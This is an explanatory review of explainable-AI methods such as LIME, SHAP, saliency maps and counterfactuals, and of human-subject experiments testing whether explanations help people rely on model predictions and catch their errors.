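# Do Explanations of AI Predictions Help People Decide Better and Catch Errors? The Evidence from Human-Subject Experiments

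## What an explanation of a model's prediction is

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine learning that develops ways to show people why a model gave its answer. A doctor given a suggested diagnosis, a bank employee given a predicted default, or a moderator given a flagged post has to decide whether to go along with the model. The usual argument for explanations is that they help people decide well and catch the model's mistakes. Researchers test this by giving some people the model's answer alone and others the answer with an explanation, then comparing what the two groups do.

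Early systems hardly needed special methods to explain their predictions. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, used hand-written rules and could print the rule behind a diagnosis. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, quote a rule that an organism that stains gram-negative and is a coccus is probably *Neisseria*. A neural network has weights instead of rules. These are numbers adjusted during training, and there are usually far too many for anyone to read. Even the small network that Wachter and colleagues trained to predict law students' grades from three inputs had 941 weights.

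A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. Its prediction is the class it assigns to an input, and its confidence is the probability it gives that class. For example, a made-up classifier sorts film reviews into positive and negative by adding up the weights of their words to get a score. "Dull" has a weight of −2.0, "Hitchcock" +3.0 and "remake" −0.4, and every other word has a weight of zero. A score above zero means "positive", and the formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) converts the score into the probability of "positive". The review "Dull Hitchcock remake" scores −2.0 + 3.0 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the model predicts "positive" with a confidence of about 65%.

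That is wrong because the reviewer disliked the film. The large weight on "Hitchcock" reflects a spurious correlation, a pattern that held in the training data (people who reviewed Hitchcock's films mostly liked them) but is not a sound basis for the prediction.

### The kinds of explanation

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) sorts the explanations most common in decision support by the user question they answer. Feature attributions answer "why?", counterfactual explanations answer "how to get a different result?", and example-based explanations answer "what else gets this result?". Another kind of explanation gives reasons in ordinary language.

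A **feature attribution** scores how much each part of the input contributed to the prediction. For the review model, we can read these scores directly from the sum. Other models require an estimation method, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists the main families. The simplest method deletes or masks part of the input and records how the output changes. Deleting "Hitchcock" takes the review's score from 0.6 to −2.4 and flips the prediction. But deleting one word at a time can miss words that matter. If a review contains both "awful" and "dreadful", and either word is enough for a model to predict "negative", then deleting just one changes nothing and both seem irrelevant.

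LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) gets round this by deleting many combinations. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) first cut the input into pieces a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels. They make thousands of copies with random pieces missing, run the model on each copy, and fit a simple linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. The linear model is limited to a few pieces, and its weights are the explanation. In symbols, LIME picks the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L measures how poorly g matches the real model f in the neighbourhood π, and Ω penalises complexity. The review has only eight combinations of present and absent words. Because its score is a sum, LIME recovers −2.0, +3.0 and −0.4 exactly. LIME does worse when the model is strongly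 non-linear even close to the input, or when the pieces can't represent what the model is using. For example, no set of image patches can explain a model that calls a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tone.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a payoff among players. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) start from the model's average output, then reveal the input's features one at a time and credit each with the change in output that follows. The credit can depend on the order in which features are revealed. Suppose a model outputs 1 when a review contains both "not" and "bad", and 0 otherwise, and that few reviews contain either word. For a review with both words, whichever is revealed second gets nearly all the credit. SHAP averages over every possible order, so each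 word gets about half. Lundberg and Lee proved that only this averaging gives additive scores with three properties: the credits add up to the difference between the average output and the actual one, an absent feature gets no credit, and a feature's credit never falls when the model changes to depend on it more. The exact calculation goes through every subset of the features, so software usually approximates it.

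For a linear model with independent inputs, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and the feature's average in the training data. If "Hitchcock" has a weight of 3.0 and appears in 2% of the training reviews, its SHAP value in a review that contains it is 3.0 × (1 − 0.02) = 2.94.

| Word | Weight | Share of training reviews with the word | SHAP value | Score if the word is deleted |
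|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dull | −2.0 | 10% | −1.80 | 2.6 (positive) |
| Hitchcock | +3.0 | 2% | +2.94 | −2.4 (negative) |
| Remake | −0.4 | 5% | −0.38 | 1.0 (positive) |

Adding the three SHAP values to the average review's score of −0.16 gives 0.6. The values differ slightly from the weights because SHAP compares the review with an average one, while deleting a word compares it with a shorter one.

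A **saliency map**, or heatmap, is a feature attribution for an image, drawn as colour over the regions that mattered. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear model, in which the score is a weighted sum of pixels and the size of a pixel's weight shows how much that pixel matters. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but a linear function approximates it near any one image, and the slopes of that function can stand in for the weights. One backward pass through the network, a calculation also used in training, gives the slope for every pixel. The paper's map shows the size of each slope but not its sign. If the three words of the review were pixels, "Hitchcock" would be brightest, "dull" next and "remake" faint, and a viewer could not tell that "dull" counted against the answer.

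**Example-based explanation.** The user sees training cases similar to the one being predicted, and which cases appear depends on how similarity is measured. Suppose the training data include "Dull superhero remake", labelled negative, and "Early Hitchcock thriller", labelled positive. The superhero review shares more words with "Dull Hitchcock remake", but the thriller is nearer (a distance of 2.4 against 3.0) when each difference is multiplied by the model's weights. The choice of measure therefore determines whether the user sees a negative or a positive example for the same prediction.

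*Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) reports that distances between raw inputs reveal more about the data than about the model, which is why many methods measure distance inside the network or weight the features. A user who is shown examples that are all red and round may still think the model used the colour when it used the shape.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, instead choose the training cases whose absence would have changed this prediction most. Retraining the model without each case in turn would take too long, so they estimate each case's effect from the slope and curvature of the training error. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) calls a case's influence positive if the model would be less confident without it. For the three-word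 review, the likely candidates are glowing reviews of Hitchcock's own films, even ones that share no other word with it.

A **counterfactual explanation** describes a small change to the input that would have changed the prediction. In Wachter and colleagues' example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 but would have granted it if they earned £45,000. To find such a change, they hold the model f fixed and search for the input x′ that minimises λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′). The first term measures how far the output is from the desired result y′, and the second measures how far x′ is from the original input x. They raise λ until the output is close enough to y′, and they choose a distance d that favours changing few variables.

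In the review, "Hitchcock" is the only single word whose deletion changes the prediction. That explanation is short and true, but it leaves out "dull", which moved the score by 2.0. Such omissions matter more when the input describes a person. Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual that changes an applicant's race is evidence that race affected the decision, but a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race had no effect.

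**Rationale.** A rationale gives reasons for an answer in ordinary language. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviews the datasets from which models learn to write rationales. In one example, the task is to say whether a race dog running on the track contradicts the statement that the dog is running around its yard. The rationale is "A race track is not usually in someone's yard," a fact that highlighting the input could not supply. People wrote most of these rationales to justify the correct label, so they don't record any model's computation. Language models now write rationales too, often as reasoning before the answer. For the Hitchcock review, a fluent rationale might be "The reviewer places the film in a great director's tradition," even though nothing in the model's sum corresponds to that reason.

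### One prediction or the whole model

The explanations so far are local, meaning that each concerns one prediction. A global explanation describes how the model behaves in general. The full list of word weights is a global explanation of the review model, and a person could use it to foresee the mistake on any mildly negative review that mentions Hitchcock. Large models have no list that short, so Ribeiro and colleagues approximate a global view by picking a few local explanations that together cover the most important features.

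The review model is also readable by design, whereas LIME and SHAP add an explanation to a finished model from outside. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that added explanations must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model everywhere would be equivalent to it and make the original unnecessary. Rudin's example is a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race, so a second model built on race could reproduce most of the predictions and yield the explanation "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black", even though the original model does not use race. Rudin recommends using readable models, such as a short list of if-then rules, wherever the stakes are high.

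### Faithful and plausible explanations

Rudin's complaint concerns faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computed. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on keeping the two separate, and on testing the readability of models that are supposedly readable by design. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model is correct, which matters to someone looking for errors.

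People cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it. If they already knew how the model worked, as Jacovi and Goldberg remark, they would not need the explanation. Researchers usually test the model instead. They delete the words that the explanation marks as important, which should change the prediction (comprehensiveness), or keep only those words, which should leave it the same (sufficiency). "Hitchcock" passes both tests, because the review scores −2.4 without it and the word alone scores +3.0. For rationales, *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) compares the concepts that a language model's explanation implies were influential with the ones that were. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no method will pass such tests on every input, and they propose judging faithfulness by degree rather than as pass or fail.

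An explanation can improve people's decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heatmap over text that marks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions when the heatmap marks punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the heatmap contains no information about how the model works.

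### The argument that explanations expose errors

Ribeiro and colleagues clearly express the hope that explanations will help people catch mistakes. They imagine a doctor using a model that predicts a patient has flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and the doctor uses medical knowledge to decide whether to accept the prediction. They also describe a model that had learned to predict a diagnosis from patients' ID numbers. This fault is hard to find in the raw data but obvious when the ID number appears at the top of a list of reasons. Their best-known demonstration used a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the images.

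Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe the same hope in general terms. Nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, so people instead ask for its reasoning and check whether that reasoning is sound. Doshi-Velez and Kim were uneasy that so little evidence supported this approach, and one of the tests they proposed was whether explanations lead people to identify more errors.

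Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The explanation shows what drove the answer.
2. The explanation looks different when the answer is wrong.
3. The person notices the difference.
4. The person then acts correctly.

All four have to hold for the same case. If each held in four out of five of the cases where the ones before it held, people would correct only about 41% of the model's errors (0.8⁴). Each can be tested separately, and the Hitchcock review illustrates where they might fail.

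An explanation is faithful if it shows what drove the answer, and deletion tests can assess this without human subjects. The attribution of +3.0 to "Hitchcock" passes such a test. Researchers can also check, before showing explanations to anyone, whether those for right and wrong answers differ. The review model's explanations differ only slightly. "Early Hitchcock thriller", which it classifies correctly, also gets +3.0 for "Hitchcock" and nothing else, so only the −2.0 for "dull" distinguishes the explanation of the wrong answer. Saliency maps can differ even less. Rudin prints two for one photograph, one showing the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other the evidence for a transverse flute, and they look essentially the same.

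A person reading the attribution has to notice that a director's name is not an opinion, and could easily take it as a recommendation. Ribeiro and colleagues ran some of their tests on simulated users programmed to recognise and discount every untrustworthy feature in an explanation. This is a reasonable way to compare explanation methods, but it assumes that users notice such features, which an experiment with people would have to establish.

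Acting correctly on an explanation can be hard because a model can make a correct prediction for a bad reason. A user who has learned to distrust "Hitchcock" as a reason should overrule the model on "Dull Hitchcock remake" but accept its prediction on "Early Hitchcock thriller", where the reason is just as poor but the prediction is right. To tell the two cases apart, the user has to judge the review as well as the explanation.

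## How the experiments measure whether an explanation helps

Most experiments on whether people can make that judgement follow a similar plan. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) asked crowd workers to decide whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative. In a separate task, workers answered logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). Some participants worked alone, some saw a model's answer and its confidence, and the rest saw an explanation as well. For the reviews, the explanation was usually a feature attribution that highlighted the most influential words. For the LSAT, it was a short argument that a researcher had adapted from a prep book.

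In a between-subjects design, researchers randomly assign each participant to one condition. In a within-subjects design, each person goes through several conditions. This cancels out differences in ability between people, but what they learn in one condition can affect how they behave in the next, so researchers vary the order. Some studies mix the two designs. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Each participant got explanations either throughout or not at all, but half of the participants solved both easy and medium mazes.

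Researchers also decide how often the model is right. If it were much more accurate than people, copying it would be the best strategy, and anything that encouraged copying would look helpful. Bansal and colleagues found in pilot studies that people working alone got 87% of beer reviews and 85% of book reviews right, so they picked 50 reviews of each kind on which the model scored 84%. On their 20 LSAT questions, the model scored 65% and people 67%. Vasconcelos and colleagues simulated the model, so they could make it wrong on exactly 6 of 30 mazes.

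Experimenters usually draw test items at random from the same data as the training cases. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, object that this makes the model look better than it should, because the cases it is used on in practice may differ from its training data.

The experiments also differ in pay and feedback. Bansal and colleagues paid participants five cents for each review they got right, plus a bonus if they got more than 90% right. The model scored 84%, so nobody could earn the bonus by copying it. Participants also learned after every item whether their answer was right, so they could see where the model tended to fail. Vasconcelos and colleagues mostly paid a flat $4 and gave feedback only during training, because they didn't want participants' opinions of the AI to shift during the measurements.

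Most participants are not experts. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and found that 20 used lay people or crowd workers. A crowd worker with little at stake may treat advice quite differently than a doctor would.

### Why the comparison group sees the prediction

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, showed people photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. People were right 46% of the time working alone, 68% with a simulated AI's answer, and 74% with an answer and an explanation. The answer therefore accounts for 22 points of the 28-point gain and the explanation for 6, a split that can be measured only because one group saw the answer without an explanation. The estimate is rough because that group had just 19 people.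 The simulated AI was right 75% of the time, so even the people given explanations did no better than the AI alone.

Bansal and colleagues made the test stricter by showing the model's confidence to the comparison group as well. Most models can produce a confidence score, so an explanation is only worth having if it helps people more than the score alone does.

Comparing explained predictions with predictions alone can't separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of showing any explanation. Lai and Tan's 2019 experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews included a placebo, a heatmap that highlighted words at random. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalysed the data and found that real heatmaps raised accuracy by 10 percentage points over the prediction alone, and random ones by 7. The model was right about 87% of the time and unaided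 people only 51%, so anything that made people accept more of its answers would raise their accuracy, which is probably why even random highlighting helped. Few experiments have a placebo condition, and without one it is hard to know how much of a gain comes from the explanation's content.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman also prove that an explanation computed from the input and the prediction can't help an ideal reasoner who already has both, because it adds no information. It can help real people only by getting them to use information they would otherwise miss. If people already use most of the information in the input, no explanation can help much, and researchers can check for this beforehand by running a pilot study without explanations.

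### Overreliance, underreliance and recovery

Every decision with a model's help falls into one of four cells.

| | The model's answer is right | The model's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The person accepts it** | Correct decision | Overreliance |
| **The person rejects it** | Underreliance | Recovery, if the person's own answer is right |

Vasconcelos and colleagues measure overreliance as the percentage of the model's wrong answers that people accept. Underreliance is the percentage of right answers that they reject, and the recovery rate is the percentage of wrong answers that they replace with right ones. If there are only two options, rejecting a wrong answer means choosing the right one, so the recovery rate is 100% minus overreliance. On an LSAT question with four options, a person can reject a wrong answer and pick another wrong one.

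The measured rate of overreliance also depends on the number of answer options. Someone who guesses at random between two options will appear to accept half of the model's wrong answers, even if they ignore the model. Partly for this reason, Vasconcelos and colleagues gave their mazes four possible exits, which reduces the share accepted by random guessing to a quarter.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that a final decision can be correct in only two ways: the person accepts a right answer or overrides a wrong one. Let p be the model's accuracy, a the share of its right answers that people accept, and r the recovery rate. The first way accounts for p·a of all decisions and the second for (1 − p)·r, so

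accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·r.

Complementary performance means that a person and a model together do better than either does alone. If p is the model's accuracy, a is the share of its right answers that people accept, and r is the share of its wrong answers that people correct, their combined accuracy is p·a + (1 − p)·r. This exceeds p only if (1 − p)·r > p·(1 − a), so people must correct more wrong answers than the number of right answers they reject. This is hard with a good model. If it is right 90% of the time and people reject 5% of its right answers, they need to correct 45% of its wrong answers to match its accuracy.

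Suppose people who see only the AI's prediction accept 90% of its right answers and correct 50% of its wrong ones. Suppose also that an explanation makes them more likely to agree with the AI, so they accept 95% of its right answers but correct only 20% of its wrong ones.

| Model's accuracy | Accuracy with prediction only | Accuracy with explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86.0% | 87.5% | +1.5 points |
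| 60% | 74.0% | 65.0% | −9.0 points |

With the better model the explanation looks like a modest success, even though people now correct 20 of every 100 errors instead of 50. The gain in a counts nine times as heavily as the loss in r, because right answers are nine times as common. The two effects cancel out at a model accuracy of about 86%. (In practice a and r would probably change as well, since people tend to accept more from a model that seems reliable.)

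An experiment that reports only average accuracy can miss a sharp drop in how many AI errors people catch. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported accuracy, 13 overreliance and 8 underreliance, and the review had already excluded studies that reported only accuracy or agreement. How often people correct the AI's wrong answers is also harder to measure precisely than how often they accept its right ones. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, the model was wrong on 8 of the 50 reviews, so each participant had 42 chances to accept a right answer and only 8 to correct a wrong one.

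The table doesn't show whether a person accepted an answer because they recognised good advice or because they already thought the same thing. To find out, researchers ask for the person's own answer before showing the model's, then look at the cases where the two differ. Relative AI reliance is how often people whose first answer was wrong switch to the model's correct one. Relative self-reliance is how often people whose first answer was right keep it when the model's is wrong. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 experiments collected a first answer in at least one part.

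Schoeffer and colleagues see two drawbacks to asking people for an answer before showing them the model's prediction. People may cling to their first answer, and in many real jobs nobody makes a decision before seeing the prediction. Committing to an answer may also make people think harder about advice that contradicts it, so this method can change the behaviour it measures.

### Ratings and proxy tasks

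Asking people whether they trust or understand a model is easier than measuring how well they decide with it. Buçinca and colleagues tested whether the answers can replace that measurement, using two kinds of explanation. The example-based explanation showed four photographs of meals that the AI had identified as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised. The same 65 people saw both kinds, one in each half of the experiment.

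Participants preferred the ingredient lists, rating their trust at 3.68 out of 5, against 3.44 for the examples, and 65% said they trusted the AI more with the lists. But when the AI was wrong, they gave the right answer 48% of the time with lists and 63% with examples. When it was right, the figures were 81% and 78%. If the AI is right 75% of the time (p = 0.75), the formula gives an overall accuracy of about 73% with lists and 74% with examples. So overall accuracy was nearly the same for both, but the lists, which participants trusted more, were 15 points worse at helping them catch the AI's errors.

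Ratings of understanding were no better a guide, because people said they understood the AI about equally well with either explanation. Raees and Papangelis also warn that people can express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them.

Another shortcut is a proxy task, in which people predict the model's output instead of making the decision themselves. Buçinca and colleagues told a separate group of 183 people how much fat each meal contained and asked what the AI would decide. They were right 64% of the time with either type of explanation. When the explanation was faulty, they were right 40% of the time with examples and 41% with lists, so the proxy task did not reveal the difference in catching errors. People trusted the examples more in the proxy task, the reverse of the result in the real task.

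Buçinca and colleagues suspect that attention explains the difference. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's decision, but they can judge a meal without reading it. When 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, which also forces attention, 8 preferred the examples, as people had in the proxy task. All of this evidence comes from one task with a simulated AI, and the differences in trust were small. But the main results held when the team repeated both online experiments, and a single clear reversal is enough to show that ratings and proxy tasks can't substitute for measured decisions.

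### How much of the loss comes from trusting too much

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the usual definition of overreliance can lead to a contradiction. With the fake hotel reviews, people working with the model were right about 75% of the time at best, while the model alone was right 87% of the time. People would have done better by accepting all of the model's advice, so they relied on it too little. Yet when researchers sort the mistakes in experiments like this one, they often find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which the usual definition counts as relying on the model too much.

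The usual definition also depends on hindsight. If a model is right on 90% of cases like the one at hand and the person is right on 10%, accepting the model's answer is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong.

Guo and colleagues instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker, who sees the case, the person's own answer and the model's answer, and knows how likely each answer is to be right. They define reliance as the probability of following the model when the two answers differ. Suppose the answers differ in 100 cases, each with two options. In 60 of these cases, the details suggest that the model has a 90% chance of being right, and in the other 40 they suggest a 20% chance. The ideal decision-maker follows the model in the first group and the person in the second. A real person might follow the model in 70 cases, 50 from the first group and 20 from the second.

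| Strategy | Expected correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always follow the model (baseline) | 62 |
| Ideal choice in every case (benchmark) | 86 |
| Ideal choice, but following the model 70 times | 80 |
| The real person | 66 |

The person falls 20 short of the benchmark. Six of those are reliance loss, which comes from following the model 70 times instead of 60. The other 14 are discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gap between baseline and benchmark, which is 24 here, giving 25% and 58%. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Telling people how accurate the model is might reduce reliance loss, but it won't necessarily help them pick out the cases where the model is wrong.

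The framework also shows when an experiment had little chance of finding complementary performance. For the hotel reviews, the benchmark was barely above the baseline because the model was so much more accurate than people. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from using people's answers as well as the model's.

In the LSAT data of Bansal and colleagues, people had much more room to improve on the baseline. With the model's help they beat it in every condition, but they achieved only a small part of the possible gain. Bansal and colleagues had argued that explanations did no better than confidence scores because people relied too much on the model. Guo and colleagues agree that people followed the model more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but they find that this lowered performance very little. Nearly all the loss was discrimination loss, and explanations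 did not significantly reduce either this loss or the loss from overreliance.

People could have accepted many wrong answers and still produced this result. Someone who accepts a lot of bad advice and rejects about as much good advice will follow the model roughly as often as the ideal decision-maker does, and so have almost no reliance loss. But the result is evidence that a general warning to trust the model less would not have helped much.

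The size of the gap is less certain. Because every LSAT question is different, an ideal decision-maker calculated directly from the data in effect knows in hindsight who was right on each one, which no real person could match. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with a more cautious benchmark that groups similar cases, and their conclusions held. The researchers suggest that explanations should show how likely the model is to be right in a given case, whereas LIME and SHAP describe only how it reached its answer.

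## Predicting what the model will do

A natural way to test explanations such as those from LIME and SHAP is to see whether they teach people how the model behaves. Simulatability is how well a person can predict a model's output. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed measuring it in two ways, and Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both with people. In **forward simulation**, a person sees an input and guesses the model's output. In **counterfactual simulation**, the person sees an input, the model's output and an edited version of the input, then guesses the output for the edited version. With the film review model, a forward question is what it will predict for "Dull Hitchcock remake". A counterfactual question is whether its "positive" will change if "superhero" replaces "Hitchcock". (It will, because "superhero" has no weight.)

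Predicting a model's output is different from knowing when that output is wrong. Someone who has memorised the word weights can predict that the model will label the Hitchcock review "positive", but has to read the review to see that the label is a mistake. Someone else may know that a model is bad at counting people in photographs, and distrust its counts, without being able to predict them. In most real decisions the model's output is already on the screen, so nobody needs to predict it. Being able to do so matters mainly as evidence that a person has learned how the model works.

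### Predicting answers and predicting failures

*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) tested how well people could predict a model that answers questions about photographs, a task called visual question answering (VQA). Some of the 280 crowd workers guessed whether the model would answer correctly, and others guessed its exact answer. Each worker got a single question, such as "Is it raining?", with 50 photographs for training and 50 for the test.

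Feedback during training made workers much better at predicting what the model would do. Without feedback, they correctly predicted whether the model would answer correctly 63% of the time, compared with 58% for always guessing that it would. Feedback added 13 points. When workers had to predict the model's exact answer, feedback raised their accuracy from 21% to 51%. They learned, for example, that the model tended to answer "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the photograph showed.

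Explanations made no significant difference to either task. The researchers tried a bar chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers (without the answers themselves), maps of the words and image regions the model weighted most, and heatmaps from a method called Grad-CAM. They showed these with feedback, without feedback, and during training only. When they tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to "hallucinate patterns" in the explanations.

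The heatmaps may still have contained useful information. A small neural network predicted the model's failures with 73% accuracy from the question and the Grad-CAM heatmap, compared with 65% from the question and features of the photograph. The network learned from far more examples than any worker saw, so comparing its accuracy with theirs is not fair. But the result suggests that the heatmaps for right and wrong answers differed in ways people failed to notice.

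### Five methods compared

Simulation tests are easy to design badly, because people can score well without understanding the model. A LIME explanation can include the model's predicted probability, so a person who sees it for the test input can read off the answer. And if a model is right 90% of the time, someone who knows the subject can score 90% by giving the true answers and ignoring the model. Hase and Bansal therefore never showed explanations for the test inputs, and used equal numbers of right and wrong model predictions.

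The researchers tested 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified single-sentence film reviews, and the other predicted from a table of personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000. In the forward simulation test, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output on new inputs. They repeated the test after studying the same 16 examples with explanations. In the counterfactual simulation test, they predicted the model's output on edited inputs, first without and then with explanations of its original predictions.

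The experiment tested four methods besides LIME. Anchor gives a condition that nearly guarantees the prediction, such as the presence of the word "bittersweet". Prototype shows a similar case and the features that make it similar. Decision Boundary changes the input step by step until the prediction flips. Composite combines the other methods. The table shows how many percentage points students' accuracy changed after they saw explanations. It splits the same 2,166 responses two ways, by type of data and by type of test.

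| | Text | Tabular data | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two changes in bold are statistically significant. With 20 comparisons, about one would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if no explanation worked. Students also saw the same material a second time before the final round, so practice may account for part of any gain. But the margins of error are about 8 to 13 points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect.

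Students' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped. Composite was among the best-rated methods but produced no clear improvement. For text, a rating of 5 instead of 4 out of 7 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points.

One test item illustrates how a local explanation can carry over to a new input. The model rated "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The edited version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" but kept "funny" and "moment". LIME had attributed the positive rating mostly to those two words, so a reader could infer that the prediction would stay positive. With LIME or Prototype, 5 of 6 responses were right, up from 3 of 6.

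The model also rated the other item as positive. It began "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events". The edit changed "bittersweet" to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid", and the prediction became negative. Anchor's rule was that "bittersweet" makes the prediction positive, which doesn't apply to reviews without that word. LIME gave every word a tiny weight, so no edit looked important. Only 7 of 13 responses were right, and none of the methods improved on the first round.

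### Editing the input to change the prediction

Some of Hase and Bansal's students said they struggled to remember what they had learned by the time of the test. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) reduced this problem by giving a test item after every two training items. Its 173 crowd workers guessed whether a model would classify a hotel review as genuine or fake, then had up to three minutes to edit the review to lower the model's confidence without changing the experience it described. The confidence updated as they typed. During training, highlights showed which words mattered, but the test had no highlights.

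One of the models was linear, so its word weights were a perfectly faithful explanation. People who had studied the weights correctly predicted the model's output 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% for people who had not. While the weights were visible, people could flip 37% of the model's predictions, compared with 8% for people without them. After the weights were removed, people who had seen them could flip 16%, and people who had not could flip 15%.

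The other model was BERT, a neural network for language. Its explanations came from LIME, from integrated gradients (a feature attribution method that adds up a network's slopes along a path from a blank input to the real one), or from a linear "student" model the researchers trained to imitate BERT. One group saw the student's word weights as highlights, and another saw the highlights and a list of the 20 words the student associated most strongly with each class.

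| Explanation during training | Predicted BERT's output | Flipped its prediction in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% |
| Student's weights | 60.5% | 21.3% |
| Student's weights and word list | 55.7% | 31.6% |

No explanation significantly improved prediction, but the word list helped people manipulate the model. Arora and colleagues suggest that people can learn a few associations and use them without understanding how all the words combine. Someone who knows that a word makes a review look fake can delete it, but predicting the model's output requires weighing that word against all the others. They also cite Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, whose participants could simulate a two-input linear model of property prices but not an eight-input one.

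More recent evidence also suggests that global explanations of small models can be useful, though the best format varies. In *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), 340 people predicted the output of models that used six attributes to judge either wine quality or whether a mushroom was edible. Weights helped most with wine, where the attributes had roughly linear effects, and a decision tree of if-then rules helped most with mushrooms, where the effects were nonlinear. But people found the rules hard to apply from memory. They also did worse at counterfactual simulation, which required working backwards to find a change that would alter the output, than at forward simulation.

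### When a language model explains itself

A rationale can contain a general principle, which should make it easier to apply to new cases than a list of highlighted words. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) measured how often such expectations are correct. In one mismatch, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there seldom eat pork, but then answered that it was not hard to find pork belly there. Across yes-or-no questions, the models' answers matched what people inferred from the rationales about 80% of the time. How plausible people found a rationale did not predict how often their inferences from it matched the model's answers.

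That figure doesn't show how well people would have predicted the answers without a rationale. Hong and Roth (2026) tested this in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* Twenty-eight volunteers saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question. They predicted the model's answer to the follow-up, then predicted again after reading its rationale. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions in 700, and average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Hong and Roth conclude in their abstract that explanations "consistently improve" accuracy for both people and language models, which is a generous reading of a two-point gain. The gain was largest (6 points) for follow-ups that added background facts, while accuracy fell by 2 points on one set of follow-ups written by a language model.

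The volunteers' notes suggest why they were more confident than accurate. Rationales helped when they stated a criterion that applied directly to the follow-up, but were little use when the follow-up changed a condition they had not mentioned. Sometimes a persuasive detail irrelevant to the model's next answer led people to abandon a correct prediction. One participant reasoned that because the rationale had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, the model would judge police work dangerous.

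Language models that stood in for the volunteers gained far more from the rationales, about 15 points for a strong model and 30 for a weak one. The models agreed with the humans' yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time, so their scores are a poor substitute for human results. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found that language models often predict a classifier's output by classifying the input themselves, and that explanations have little effect on their predictions.

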